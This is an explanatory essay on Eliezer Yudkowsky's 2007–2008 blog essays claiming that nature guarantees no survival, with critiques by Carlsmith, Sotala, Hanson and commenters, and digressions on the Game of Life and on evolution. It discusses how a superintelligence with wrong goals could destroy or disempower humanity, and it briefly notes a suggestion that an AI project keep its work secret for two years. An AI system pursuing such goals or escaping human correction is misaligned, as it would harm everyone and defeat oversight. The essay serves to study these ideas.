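# The claim that nature offers no safety net, in rationalist essays on superintelligence, 2007–2008

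## Which essays made this argument, and what were they arguing against?

In 2007 and 2008 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published essays on the blog Overcoming Bias about the danger of building a machine far more intelligent than people. They rest on the claim that nothing in the laws of physics protects humanity from extinction, so a mistake that kills everyone can happen just as an ordinary one can. Yudkowsky thought that careless work on AI would very probably be such a mistake, and that nobody would be left to correct it.

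Overcoming Bias was a blog about how human reasoning goes wrong. Its two main writers, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disagreed about AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their dispute, most of which took place on the blog in late 2008. The writers and readers of the blog and of LessWrong, its 2009 offshoot, are known as rationalists, meaning people who study how to reason better.

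Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit he had co-founded in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. "Singularity" here means the arrival of minds smarter than human ones and the upheaval that would follow. The institute originally aimed to bring this about as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Around 2003 it turned to making such a mind safe. In much of his 2008 writing, Yudkowsky explains why the original aim had been a mistake.

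A superintelligence is a mind far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Yudkowsky quotes in later work, described the idea in 1965, writing of a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good added that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still.

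"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name in this period for an AI that reliably does what is good for people. The capital F marks a technical term rather than a pleasant manner. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early technical document by Yudkowsky, set out the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. The usual word now is "alignment", which means giving an AI the goals and conduct its makers intend. An aligned AI in this sense would not be Friendly if its makers intended something bad or merely parochial. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from December 2008, Yudkowsky insisted that programmers should not write their own values into a Friendly AI, but should have it work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

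### The essays in order

Yudkowsky wrote everything on this list. The 2008 dates come from the archive pages of GreaterWrong (2008), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, which now hosts his old posts.

- **November 2007.** Several essays on evolution, among them *An Alien God* and *Evolving to Extinction*. They describe natural selection as a designer without foresight or purpose, which can drive a species to extinction.
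- **22 May 2008.** *That Alien Message*, a parable in which a civilisation outthinks the much slower beings who believe they are in charge of it.
- **30 September 2008.** *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, on how Yudkowsky came to abandon his early plans for building AI.
- **4 October 2008.** *Beyond the Reach of God*, on living in a universe whose laws take no account of whether an outcome is fair or survivable.
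- **6 October 2008.** *On Doing the Impossible*, on how "impossible" often means only that the speaker sees no way to do a thing.
- **7 October 2008.** *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, on the difference between straining at familiar methods and trying unfamiliar ones.
- **8 October 2008.** *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, on attempting Friendly AI with the intent to succeed even though it looks impossible.

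Five of these essays appeared within nine days, right after a month of autobiographical posts, and that order matters for reading them. Yudkowsky opens *Beyond the Reach of God* by saying he invented its central thought experiment "to smash my own optimism". So he first used the argument about nature to correct his own habit of mind. It may hold more widely, but it needs support beyond how he came to it.

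### The younger Yudkowsky

In the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky argues mainly against his earlier self, whom he treats almost as another person and labels by year, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001". In *Raised in Technophilia*, posted on 17 September, Yudkowsky (2008) traces his earlier outlook to a book he read at the age of nine, Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, in which Pournelle answered writers who predicted famine and exhausted resources. From it, he came to see history as scientists and engineers making life better while frightened people tried to stop them. Anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits then sounded to him like one of the frightened people.

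Even in 2008, Yudkowsky thought the attitude was supported by evidence. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by screening out harmful medicines, and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying useful ones. A commenter on the essay called Emiya later objected to extending this from medicine to technology as a whole. Emiya argued that an unsafe steam engine in 1800 might have killed some dozens of people, and that a record of accidents that size can't account for technology's growing power to destroy. The objection seems right, and Yudkowsky's own change of mind went in the same direction.

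Yudkowsky's thinking changed slowly, though. At first he thought that only individual lives were at stake in the future. Then, in 1997 or 1998, he got into an argument about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of machines atom by atom. Others said that defence against such machines would be easy, and some spoke of unassailable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that attack had had the advantage over defence since 1945. While winning this point, he noticed, apparently for the first time, that the survival of intelligent life on Earth was at risk.

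In *Raised in Technophilia*, he says the discovery gave him a new reason to build AI as fast as possible. He had wanted to do so because AI would be good, and now he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology. He had come to believe that humanity could be lost, but he still thought that if people survived long enough to reach the Singularity, it would be too smart to go wrong.

He kept this confidence even after he became interested in Friendly AI. By 2001 he was recommending that designers take an AI's goals seriously, but as a precaution, reasoning that a design known to be Friendly is preferable to one that might not be. He doubted that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips, the stock example of a worthless goal. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he compares himself to a teenager who skips the seat belt, agreeing that crashes kill people but not quite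 believing that he could die in one.

### The change of mind in 2002

According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (25 September 2008), this ended when he thought up a plot device for a science-fiction story he never finished. He had been treating human intelligence and natural selection, which both produce designs, as opposites. For the story, he imagined a physical effect that forces a certain outcome to occur, and therefore forces whatever earlier events lead up to it. The effect neither thinks nor evolves. This third case let him ask what all three had in common, and he answered that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

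This abstract point overturned a plan for building AI because it removed a reason to expect that a clever enough machine would correct its own goals. The old way of thinking described intelligence as the pursuit of goals. Because "goal" is a word borrowed from human psychology, it suggested that such a machine would see that its goals were foolish, or were not what its programmers had meant, and pick better ones. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a physical effect that narrows outcomes, and nothing in such an effect reviews the target. The AI has a model that links possible actions to their results, and a utility function, which is a rule that scores those results. With a different rule, the same machinery would steer toward a different outcome just as competently.

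He then looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that, so far as it was coherent, it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. It would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and energy stored for no purpose.

Readers objected in the comments under the essay. One of them, Roko, argued that a mind need not be an optimization process as Yudkowsky had described it, and that the mathematical neatness of a utility maximiser is no reason to build one. Yudkowsky granted that humans are not maximisers of this sort, but he stood by his insight. Both can be right, because the insight is that a machine can be very competent and still pursue a worthless goal. The story of his conversion does not show whether the AI systems people build will be like that.

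As a result, Yudkowsky stopped. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he dates the decision to late 2002 and describes it as learning to say that he was not ready to write code, an admission that lost him a good deal of standing among people trying to build general AI. He puts the lesson in one much-repeated sentence: "Nature was allowed to kill me." Being the most careful project in the field would not help if that was still not careful enough, and a good argument for taking a risk would not change what the risk does. He concluded that the only safe policy for someone as ignorant as he had been was to refuse to go ahead until positively sure of the ground.

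The date is uncertain, though the argument doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he is unsure of the order of these events, or even the year, and that people who were present had already corrected him once. A commenter there remembered most of them happening about a year earlier, while the LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the final realisation in 2003.

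A more important question came from a reader signing as Cormac, who asked in the comments on the 30 September essay how much Yudkowsky's large past errors had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. That history might show that he has finally seen the danger, or that he tends to hold sweeping views about AI with great confidence and has replaced one with another.

Besides his own earlier views, Yudkowsky's targets included AI researchers who told him that if he delayed for the sake of safety, less careful projects would build AI first. He had once made the same argument. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that losing a race felt real to these researchers and killing six billion people did not, though he conceded that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking. His explanation is a guess about their psychology, and it doesn't answer their argument, because a rival's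 careless AI would be just as deadly if someone else had held back.

### The first-try claim, and who else made it

Later readers have drawn from these essays the claim that alignment must work the first time it is tried on a superintelligence (the "first-try claim"). The reasoning is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy or permanently disempower the people who could have fixed it, and that success with weaker systems does not guarantee success with a superintelligence.

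The essays seldom say outright that nature offers no safety net. *Beyond the Reach of God* mentions a challenge "where death is the price of a single failure", but as an example of what a superintelligence could face without fear. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* Yudkowsky remarks that "sometimes a single failure isn't acceptable", but he is discussing a game of persuasion that a player could lose and then play again. He came closest to a direct statement on 11 December 2008 in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he wrote that responsible AI researchers are those who understand "that a single misstep could be fatal", and that testing is not enough to guarantee that an AI has taken on the intended values. That post lists his positions without justifying them, as he says at the top, so a reader has to assemble the argument from the other essays.

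Yudkowsky recalls an older form of this idea from Pournelle, who repeatedly warned that in space a person who is careless just once in sealing a pressure suit will die. Yudkowsky says he ignored the warning as a boy because in novels this happened to minor characters. A reader called Nominull replied in the comments that the warning is really advice about suits, which should be very hard to seal carelessly. This is a good reply, because people need not be flawless to survive where mistakes are fatal if someone has already built equipment that tolerates mistakes. The builders of the first suit, however, have no such equipment to rely on.

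Apparently no one else on the blog made a similar argument in a post, though the evidence has gaps. GreaterWrong's lists for mid-August to mid-November 2008 leave out Hanson's posts, and the only author they show besides Yudkowsky is Katja Grace, none of whose titles concerns AI. Similar ideas did appear in the comments. In September a reader named Lara Foster wrote under *Raised in Technophilia* that a self-improving AI might seem to act in people's interest early on, with its problems becoming obvious only once it was far more intelligent than they were. This is the second part of the first-try claim, stated more plainly than Yudkowsky had stated it. In October another reader assumed that the aim of Friendly AI was to get things perfectly right on the first try.

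Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, disagreed in a comment on the 30 September essay. He understood Yudkowsky to be proposing to solve Friendliness completely before building a powerful AI, and he called that risky. He wrote that people working without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and that someone else would probably build a powerful AI first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in finishing sooner with a plan that nobody knows is good.

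Hanson, the blog's other main author, doubted that the decisive moment would come without warning. Yudkowsky had allowed that an AI's leap in ability might take as long as two years, and said his argument would still hold. Hanson replied in the comments of 11 December that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that a project can keep a secret for two years. Another reader asked how many people Yudkowsky expected to stay quiet for that long, and what he would do about an insider who threatened to go public unless the programming changed.

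## What does it mean to say that nature offers no protection?

Hanson and Legg disagreed with Yudkowsky about how AI development would go. His claim about nature is more basic, since its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone ever builds an AI. He argues for it most fully in *Beyond the Reach of God*, where he calls this lack of protection "absolute, utter, exceptionless neutrality".

To say that nature offers no protection is to call it neutral, not hostile. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), quotes what Yudkowsky wrote after his brother Yehuda died at nineteen. Yudkowsky was furious, but he added, "I do not believe the universe to be evil". Carlsmith calls the wider outlook "deep atheism", which means giving up belief in God and also no longer expecting anything else, whether tradition, teachers or intelligence itself, to fill God's place.

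### The child's God

Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family, and he begins with the God he believed in as a small boy. This God did not fetch lemonade from the refrigerator or grant every prayer. This did not trouble him, since loving parents also refuse things. As an adult, he thinks it would be a poor life if every wish came true immediately. He says even a Friendly AI might turn down requests.

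The boy was sure, though, that God would step in if things got horrible enough. Parents may want a child to grow up self-reliant, but hardly any would stand by while a car ran over their toddler. A child can argue about exactly where God would draw the line, but true annihilation, a death that leaves no soul behind, is clearly past it. Believing in this God changes what the child expects to happen. Yudkowsky has no interest in the God of some adult believers, who never intervenes however bad things get. He thinks people invented that God to keep their belief safe from evidence.

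He then considers a simulated universe, which would still be within this God's reach. If a programmer built one containing beings who can suffer, and its rules condemned one of them to endless torture for no reason, a God who is everywhere could intervene by changing the state of the computer's transistors.

But instead of running a program, the programmer could ask what the mathematical result would be, given these starting conditions and these rules. God could not change the answer without doing something logically impossible, a power Yudkowsky doesn't remember believing in even when he was very young. God could still interfere with any computer that ran the rules, but its output would then no longer show what the rules yield.

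In the world this question describes, each moment follows from the one before and nothing checks the result. Viruses evolve and make people ill, and the illness isn't meant to teach them anything. Conscious wolves might eat conscious cows, which have no hands to improve their lives. A conqueror like Genghis Khan can murder a million people and live more happily than most. Yudkowsky writes that the victims survive "only if the right cells happen to be 0 or 1", and then asks whether this world is starting to sound familiar.

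This would be a weak argument for atheism, because a believer can accept every step and answer that the real world does have a God in it. Yudkowsky is writing for readers who have already decided that it doesn't, but who may not have noticed how many other beliefs they should give up as a result.

### Three live cells

Yudkowsky's model of a world run by rules alone is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It takes place on an endless grid of squares, or cells. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At every step, all the cells change together:

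- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A live cell with any other number of live neighbours dies.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other dead cell stays dead.

Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary leaves out the births, so read literally, it would never let anything new appear on the grid, but this slip doesn't affect his argument. The simple rules can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. In principle, a large enough pattern could therefore be a thinking being, though Yudkowsky expects it would be fragile and awkward.

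Three live cells are enough to show what he means by neutrality. Here they are in a row and then on a diagonal, with `#` for a live cell:

```
            start       step 1      step 2

row         . . . . .   . . . . .   . . . . .
            . . . . .   . . # . .   . . . . .
            . # # # .   . . # . .   . # # # .
            . . . . .   . . # . .   . . . . .
            . . . . .   . . . . .   . . . . .

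diagonal    . . . . .   . . . . .   . . . . .
            . # . . .   . . . . .   . . . . .
            . . # . .   . . # . .   . . . . .
            . . . # .   . . . . .   . . . . .
            . . . . .   . . . . .   . . . . .
```

In the row, each end cell has one live neighbour and dies, while the middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below the middle one each touch all three live cells, so both come alive and the row becomes a column. By the same reasoning, the column turns back into a row at the next step, and the pattern alternates between the two forever.

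When the three live cells lie on a diagonal, the end cells again have one live neighbour each and die, and the middle cell has two and lives. But no dead cell touches more than two live ones, so nothing comes alive. The remaining cell has no live neighbours, so it dies at the second step and the grid is empty.

In Conway's Game of Life, a row of three live cells lasts forever, while a diagonal of three soon vanishes, because only the row has empty cells that border three live ones. An onlooker might feel that the diagonal deserved to last as much as the row did, but the rules take no account of that. If the three cells form a corner instead, the dead cell inside the corner comes alive, and the resulting square of four never changes, although no rule mentions squares.

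Size doesn't protect a pattern in the Game of Life. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, pointed out that a diagonal chain of any length loses its two end cells at every step until nothing remains. A chain of a thousand cells is therefore gone after 500 steps.

A toy world like this shows that a world can be perfectly orderly even if nothing in its laws favours survival, so the orderliness of the real world is no reason to think it protects us. The toy world can't show what our own physics is like, but the known laws of physics deal in quantities such as mass, charge and energy, and none of them has a term for whether anyone survives.

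### What unbelievers still trust

Yudkowsky compares two worlds, the God-universe and the Nature-universe, so that readers can notice when they reason as if they lived in the first. He thinks many atheists still feel that certain things are not allowed to happen. He once felt this about human extinction. Others may feel it about democracy, technology, or "positive-sum games", meaning dealings that benefit everyone involved.

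He calls such things sacred. By his test, a person who holds something sacred may admit that it sometimes goes wrong, but believes it can't lead to anything really terrible, or can't suffer lasting damage without some compensating benefit. They might believe, for example, that modern liberal democracies will never legalise torture, or that no single invention could do more harm than all earlier technology has done good.

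A related habit is to expect large effects to have large causes. Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the idea that the Second World War depended on the chance of Hitler's conception, which is open to dispute. A less familiar one is cryonics, the practice of preserving dead people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. If it works, Yudkowsky says, a programmer who signed some papers and bought life insurance may go on into the far future while Einstein rots in a grave. That would be ridiculous, and a just God wouldn't permit it, but the ridiculousness is no evidence against cryonics, whether or not one shares his hopes for it.

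He also proposes that before arguing about how likely a disaster is, a person should be able to picture at least one lawful universe in which it happens. Anyone who can't do this isn't "yet ready to argue probabilities". Passing this test shows only that the disaster is possible, not that it is likely, and Carlsmith's main criticism concerns this gap between having no guarantee of safety and being in danger.

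Yudkowsky's diagnosis behind the test is harder to accept as it stands. He says people's clever arguments against disaster come from a deeper belief that disaster isn't allowed, but his evidence is mostly his own case. Someone who has studied the record of democracies and concluded that they rarely legalise torture may sound like someone who can't bear to imagine it, yet only the second is mistaken about what kind of universe this is. To tell them apart, one would have to ask what would change their minds.

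Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky writes that a twelfth-century peasant could do nothing to escape annihilation. Unlike a school examination, whose difficulty is set to suit the pupils, the plague was an uncalibrated challenge, one whose difficulty nobody had matched to the medical knowledge of the people who caught it. When the penalty for failing such a challenge is death, people who fail it die, and Yudkowsky adds that "it isn't any different for planets".

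A planet is much harder to kill than a peasant, because billions of people live on it in many different places and most things that kill some of them do not affect the rest. But no law guarantees that a civilisation will survive, just as no rule of the Game of Life guarantees that a thousand cells will outlast three. Yudkowsky applies the point to his fellow rationalists too. Knowing all this would not have saved the peasant, and readers treat rationality as sacred if they assume that a rationalist who fully understood the danger must be able to find a way out.

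### "Allowed to kill me"

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, written four days earlier, draws practical lessons from the same idea. When Yudkowsky says nature is "allowed" to kill him, he is speaking figuratively, since no one gives nature permission.

One lesson is that he was "not being graded on a curve", so doing better than his rivals might not be enough. A teacher who grades on a curve gives the best paper the top mark even if it is bad. But if five engineers each design a bridge for a forty-tonne lorry, and the best design can carry only thirty tonnes, even that bridge will collapse under the lorry. AI projects compete for money and reputation roughly as pupils compete on a curve, and it is natural for the people running them to measure themselves against their rivals.

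Good arguments for taking a risk did not reduce it either. A revolver with one round in its six chambers will go off one time in six, whether the person pulling the trigger has a silly reason or an excellent one. An argument showing that the chambers are empty should change the estimate, because it is evidence about the gun. But when Yudkowsky looked back at his old arguments, he found mostly reasons to put up with the danger. He had said that he was allowing for the chance of a fundamental mistake, and had then explained why it was worth going ahead anyway, which did nothing to correct the mistake.

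Yudkowsky writes that someone who doesn't know how a thing works also "cannot model the penalty of ignorance." When he later warned other people who wanted to build AI, they told him they didn't know that their plans couldn't work, and asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. But not knowing which ticket will win doesn't give someone an even chance of holding it. Yudkowsky thought very few of the possible designs for a powerful AI would turn out well for people, so not knowing whether a design was one of them was a reason to expect it to turn out badly.

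His rule is therefore not to go ahead until he is sure it is safe. He compares breaking it to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine. There are many clever arguments for taking the step, he says, but they sound less clever to someone who has seen the explosion.

The rule is flawed because it treats standing still as safe, which is usually right in a minefield but doesn't follow from nature's neutrality. If nature is neutral, it doesn't protect people who wait either, and the twelfth-century peasant died without trying anything new. The younger Yudkowsky worried, rightly or wrongly, about what nanotechnology would do to people who waited. One commenter under the essay made a similar complaint, linking to a piece on the risks of caution and remarking that the race doesn't usually go to the most cautious. The rule therefore also depends on the belief that this particular step is very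 likely to kill, and Yudkowsky's grounds for that belief concern AI.

Another reader asked about the essay's closing thought, that a person could do everything they were "supposed to do" and still die, and wanted to know who decides what a person is supposed to do. A third reader took the phrase to mean everything one has learned about being a good scientist or a good person, including assumptions absorbed too early to question. On that reading, a person can respond by looking for better rules than the ones they were taught. A fourth reader went further and said that a person can take the course that really is best and still come to harm. This also follows directly from nature's neutrality, but it has no bearing on what anyone should do, because a person can still only improve the odds.

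### Evolution as the first example

Yudkowsky had made much the same argument about living things eleven months earlier. Evolution is a useful example because it does not care about living things, though they look like the work of someone who does. Rabbits have legs for running and foxes have jaws for tearing, so it is easy to assume that whatever made them wants them to do well.

In *An Alien God*, from 2 November 2007, Yudkowsky argues that natural selection consists entirely of genes becoming more common when their effects lead to more copies of them in the next generation. No "Evolution Fairy" looks over the results and decides what would be a good idea. He describes selection as being like water flowing downhill, "and equally benevolent". One of his examples is the old elephant, which starves slowly once its last set of teeth has fallen out. The elephant won't breed again, so a quick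 or painless death would not make its genes any less common. A human negotiator could easily win this concession, but Yudkowsky finds "no advocate for the elephants anywhere in the system".

In *Evolving to Extinction*, published two weeks later, Yudkowsky argues that evolution doesn't protect species any more than it protects individual animals. He begins with the ratio of sons to daughters. If each mother in one group has two sons and two daughters, and each mother in another has one son and three daughters, the second group grows faster, because one male can father many young. It has 50 per cent more grandchildren and 125 per cent more great-grandchildren.

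Most species nevertheless produce about as many males as females. Every child has one father and one mother, so when males are scarce, each male fathers more young on average than each female bears. In a population with ten females to every male, a mother who bore only sons would have about ten times as many grandchildren as one who bore the same number of daughters. Genes for bearing sons therefore spread until males are no longer scarce. Even a species that started with the sex ratio best for it would lose that ratio in this way.

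Here the species only grows more slowly than it might have, but Yudkowsky's next case is lethal. Some mice carry a gene on the male sex chromosome that makes a male father only sons, all of them carriers. An ordinary father of four passes his male chromosome to two sons on average, while a carrier passes his to four. If carriers are as likely to mate as other males, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers doubles every generation. Starting from one male in a thousand, about half the males would be carriers after ten generations, and all but about one in a thousand after twenty. By then only about one newborn in two thousand would be female. The gene's share keeps growing even as the species runs out of mothers, because it depends only on how many copies the gene leaves compared with the other version of the same chromosome.

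These mice still exist, and Yudkowsky reports speculation that competition between separate groups of them keeps the gene rare. *Levels of Selection*, a set of university course notes by the biologist Barry Sinervo (1997), describes a better documented case involving a different gene, the t-allele. A male with one copy passes it on in 85 to 95 per cent of his sperm instead of half, which makes it spread, but a male with two copies is sterile. The geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that these two effects should balance when the t-allele makes up 70 per cent of the copies of that gene in the population, but in real populations it made up only 36 per cent.

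Sinervo explains the gap by the way mice live. Their groups are small, usually with two males and a few females. Sometimes both males have two copies of the t-allele, and then the group has no young and dies out, taking its t-alleles with it. So a gene can spread through a group until the group is gone. The species survives because there are many groups and the death of one doesn't harm the others. Yudkowsky imagines the mice in his own example learning to fly and migrating together each winter. They would probably become a single breeding population, the gene would spread to all of it, and there would be no other group left.

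He adds an imaginary "Frodo gene", which leads its carriers to give their lives to save the whole species. Their sacrifice benefits everyone, including those without the gene, but the carriers die, so the gene becomes rarer each time it is needed. If such threats keep coming, the gene disappears, and then the species does too. He also describes a species that evolves perfect copying of its DNA. Since most mutations do harm, the perfect copiers take over, but when an ice age arrives, the species has no variation left to adapt with. Perfect copying wipes out the species only when the climate changes, whereas the mouse gene can do so without any outside change.

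It is hard to say how often any of this has happened. Yudkowsky doesn't know whether anyone has observed it even in a disease, and species that died this way can no longer be counted. He argues mainly that it is mathematically possible and that nothing in the process would prevent it.

### The foxes and the beetles

*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, published on 7 November, between those two essays, is about biologists who had expected nature to be less harsh. Before 1966, Vero Wynne-Edwards and others believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. They reasoned that groups of foxes that restrained themselves would outlive groups that ate all the rabbits, and would then colonize the empty territory.

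Yudkowsky grants that this is mathematically possible. The difficulty is that the rabbits one fox spares are there for every fox to eat, including those that don't hold back. Restraint can spread only if

C/B < F<sub>ST</sub>

where C is the cost to the animal that holds back, B is the benefit to those around it, and F<sub>ST</sub> is the average relatedness of neighbours. If restraint costs one cub and saves two, C/B is one half, and neighbouring foxes would have to be about as closely related as full siblings.

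Yudkowsky cites a simulation that shows how narrow the conditions are in which restraint survives. Restraint reduced an animal's fitness by 3 per cent, a wholly restrained group did twice as well as a wholly selfish one, and each group had 25 members. Under these conditions, which favoured restraint, the two types coexisted. When the groups had 50 members, or the reduction in fitness rose to 6 per cent, the selfish type took over completely. He says that predators in the wild did not restrain themselves, and that populations of predators and prey crash all the time.

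Yudkowsky finishes with a laboratory experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles and repeatedly chose the groups with the fewest adults to found the next generation. This was the kind of selection that was supposed to produce restraint in breeding. According to Yudkowsky, the adults took to eating eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than breeding less.

Carlsmith could not find this result in the 1976 paper that Yudkowsky cites. As he reads its chart, adults from the lines bred for small groups ate fewer eggs and larvae than the control beetles, and about as many as adults from the lines bred for large groups. He saw nothing about female larvae in particular. He says the finding may come from a different paper.

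*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014), a study of evolving computer programs, mentions Wade's beetles in its introduction. It reports that after nine rounds of selection, the groups bred to be large averaged 178 beetles and the groups bred to be small averaged 20. Citing separate work, it also reports that cannibalism was lower where Wade selected for large groups and higher where he selected for small ones. That supports the gist of Yudkowsky's story, but it fits badly with Carlsmith's reading of the chart, and the paper doesn't mention female larvae either.

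The case against the restrained foxes doesn't depend on the beetles, since it also rests on the inequality and the crashing populations. But the mistake, if it is one, is awkward for this essay. Yudkowsky writes that the universe "is not subject to clever political persuasion", and he criticizes the group selectionists for settling on a picture of nature they found beautiful and then no longer checking it. Beetles that eat their daughters make a satisfying picture for someone who believes that nature is pitiless, and that preference can also mislead.

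### Guardrails

Neutral laws do not rule out protection. *Evolving to Extinction* has a good example in the body of any large animal. A cancer cell takes more than its share and outgrows its neighbours for a while, but then the animal dies and the cancer dies with it. Yudkowsky says animals can exist only because they have evolved strong mechanisms that stop their own cells from competing in this way. Those mechanisms are ordinary matter obeying ordinary laws, and they work most of the time.

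He hopes for something similar on a much larger scale. In *Beyond the Reach of God* he says that people can't change fundamental physics, but they "could build some guardrails and put down some padding", arranging matter so that it checks itself against catastrophe. In such a future a child might still burn a finger but would never be run over by a car. This protection could extend only to our future light cone, the region of space and time that we can still affect. He suggests thinking of everything outside it as though it had already happened.

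A superintelligence would make the adults in that future safer too. But somebody has to build it first, without its protection, and "building an adult is itself an adult challenge". Bodies' defences against cancer also took a very long time to evolve, and many animals died without them in the meantime.

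## Does the lack of a guarantee show that the world is dangerous?

Nothing in physics guarantees that humanity will survive, but that alone doesn't mean humanity is in much danger. A house without a lightning rod is unprotected, but its chance of being struck depends on where it stands. Yudkowsky sometimes writes as though little more than the lack of a guarantee were needed to conclude that the danger is serious. Carlsmith quotes his line "You are not safe. Ever" and asks what it is supposed to mean.

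Carlsmith thinks lines like this conflate an attitude with a factual claim. The attitude, which he calls "basic atheism", comes with any honest way of forming beliefs. Someone who wants to see the world as it is can't dismiss a possibility because it would be too horrible, and so has to accept that reality could be as bad as the evidence allows. The factual claim is that some particular thing, such as a parent, a government or a natural process, doesn't deserve trust. Equally honest people can disagree about that. Carlsmith complains that Yudkowsky often treats people who disagree with him about such claims as if they were flinching from the truth.

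Carlsmith imagines an honest reasoner who looks around, finds that their parents are sane and their civilisation competent, and becomes 99.3 per cent confident that all will be well. He doesn't think the real world is like that, and mentions untreatable pain, prison camps and animals eaten alive. He finds Yudkowsky most persuasive on death, but is less convinced by Yudkowsky's low opinion of other people and their institutions. An authority's mistakes aren't enough reason to distrust it, because a person deciding whether to check its answers also has to ask whether their own would be any better.

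He also reconstructs a reason to be pessimistic before looking at the evidence. If a good God made everything, any given thing is probably good. Without such a God, few of the ways a thing could turn out are good, just as shaking a box of sand is unlikely to make a sandcastle. But this depends on what counts as good. If it is enough that nothing suffers, the shaken sand is probably good too. The argument also matters less once there is evidence, since most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, but people still find their cars easily. Even without these problems, the argument only gives a reason to expect indifference, which can be dangerous but isn't always.

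### What vigilance costs

Carlsmith takes a further point from Kaj Sotala, a writer on LessWrong. In *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time*, Sotala answers an argument he had sometimes heard among rationalists, that nobody should feel safe because something bad could happen at any time. He points out that by the same reasoning, nobody should ever feel unsafe, because things could also go well at any time.

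He compares a person's sense of danger to the readiness levels of an American army unit. At the highest level, the soldiers are in their vehicles with the engines running. At the lowest, a few keep watch and the unit needs an hour's notice to move. An emergency is always possible, but commanders don't keep every unit at the highest level, because the soldiers would tire, the engines would burn fuel and other work would stop. They have to judge whether an emergency is likely enough to justify the highest level.

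Fear also disturbs a person's digestion and rest, and narrows their attention to the threat. Sotala thinks even a 1 per cent chance that a predator is nearby could justify fear despite these effects, but few people live with anything like that risk all the time. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of being attacked each day would have a 97 per cent chance of being attacked within a year. Fear evolved to get people to safety, so it is poorly suited to a threat they can't run from, such as an AI that somebody may build within the next decade. Working on that problem takes calm thought and enough sleep.

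One reader replied that people often discover how unprotected they are only when they need help. A family may feel safe because it has insurance, then learn that the insurer won't pay. This is a good reason to read the policy beforehand, which the family can do without being constantly afraid.

Yudkowsky is closer to Sotala than his slogan suggests. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, he tells readers who mainly want to be happy that dwelling on the fragility of life won't help them. He advises them to wear a seat belt, get health insurance and perhaps give some money to reduce the risk of extinction. He recommends dwelling on life's fragility only to people who intend to take on a deadly problem themselves.

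His thought experiment is meant only to remove the hidden assumption that disaster is impossible, so that an argument about probabilities can begin. That assumption has to go first because no evidence can change a probability of zero. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If someone gives a disaster odds of one in a million and then meets evidence that is a thousand times likelier if the disaster is coming, the odds rise to one in a thousand. If they had started at zero, the odds would still be zero.

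Yudkowsky is right that a person who feels extinction isn't allowed can't weigh the evidence for it. But once that person accepts that extinction is possible, its probability could still be one in a million or one in three, and the thought experiment doesn't help to choose between them. It is also easy to think people have ruled out an outcome in this way when they haven't, as Yudkowsky seems to have done with his main historical example.

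### Hitler's conception and Keynes's warning

Yudkowsky thinks it unreasonable to believe that the Second World War would have happened in much the same way if Hitler's parents had made love an hour earlier and a different sperm had fertilised the egg. He gathers from his reading that Hitler's personality drove most of the events, often against the advice of his generals. He says he knows of no particular evidence to the contrary, and that the main reason to doubt it would be a refusal to accept that the universe could make so little sense.

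A commenter under the essay cited as evidence the economist John Maynard Keynes, who warned in 1919 that the Treaty of Versailles ignored economic realities and would leave people desperate enough to follow anyone who offered them hope or revenge. Keynes had probably never heard of Hitler, who was then informing for the German army on a tiny political party. Mussolini was much better known. The commenter compared Europe to a dry forest, where taking away one match doesn't prevent a fire because another can start it. He added that the Marshall Plan roughly followed Keynes's advice after 1945 and that no great European war came after it. That last point is weak because much else had changed in Europe by then, including the arrival of nuclear weapons.

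Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed the twentieth century would have gone substantially differently without Hitler, and that the war might not have happened, but never that Germany would have been perfectly fine. He and the reader he was answering could both be right. A great war within a generation may have been very likely in 1919, while its date, its alliances and the murder of Europe's Jews depended on who was in charge. Another reader asked whether a war under some other German leader would still count as the Second World War, and much of the dispute depends on the answer. If tens of millions of lives depended on the details, Yudkowsky has most of the support his argument needs.

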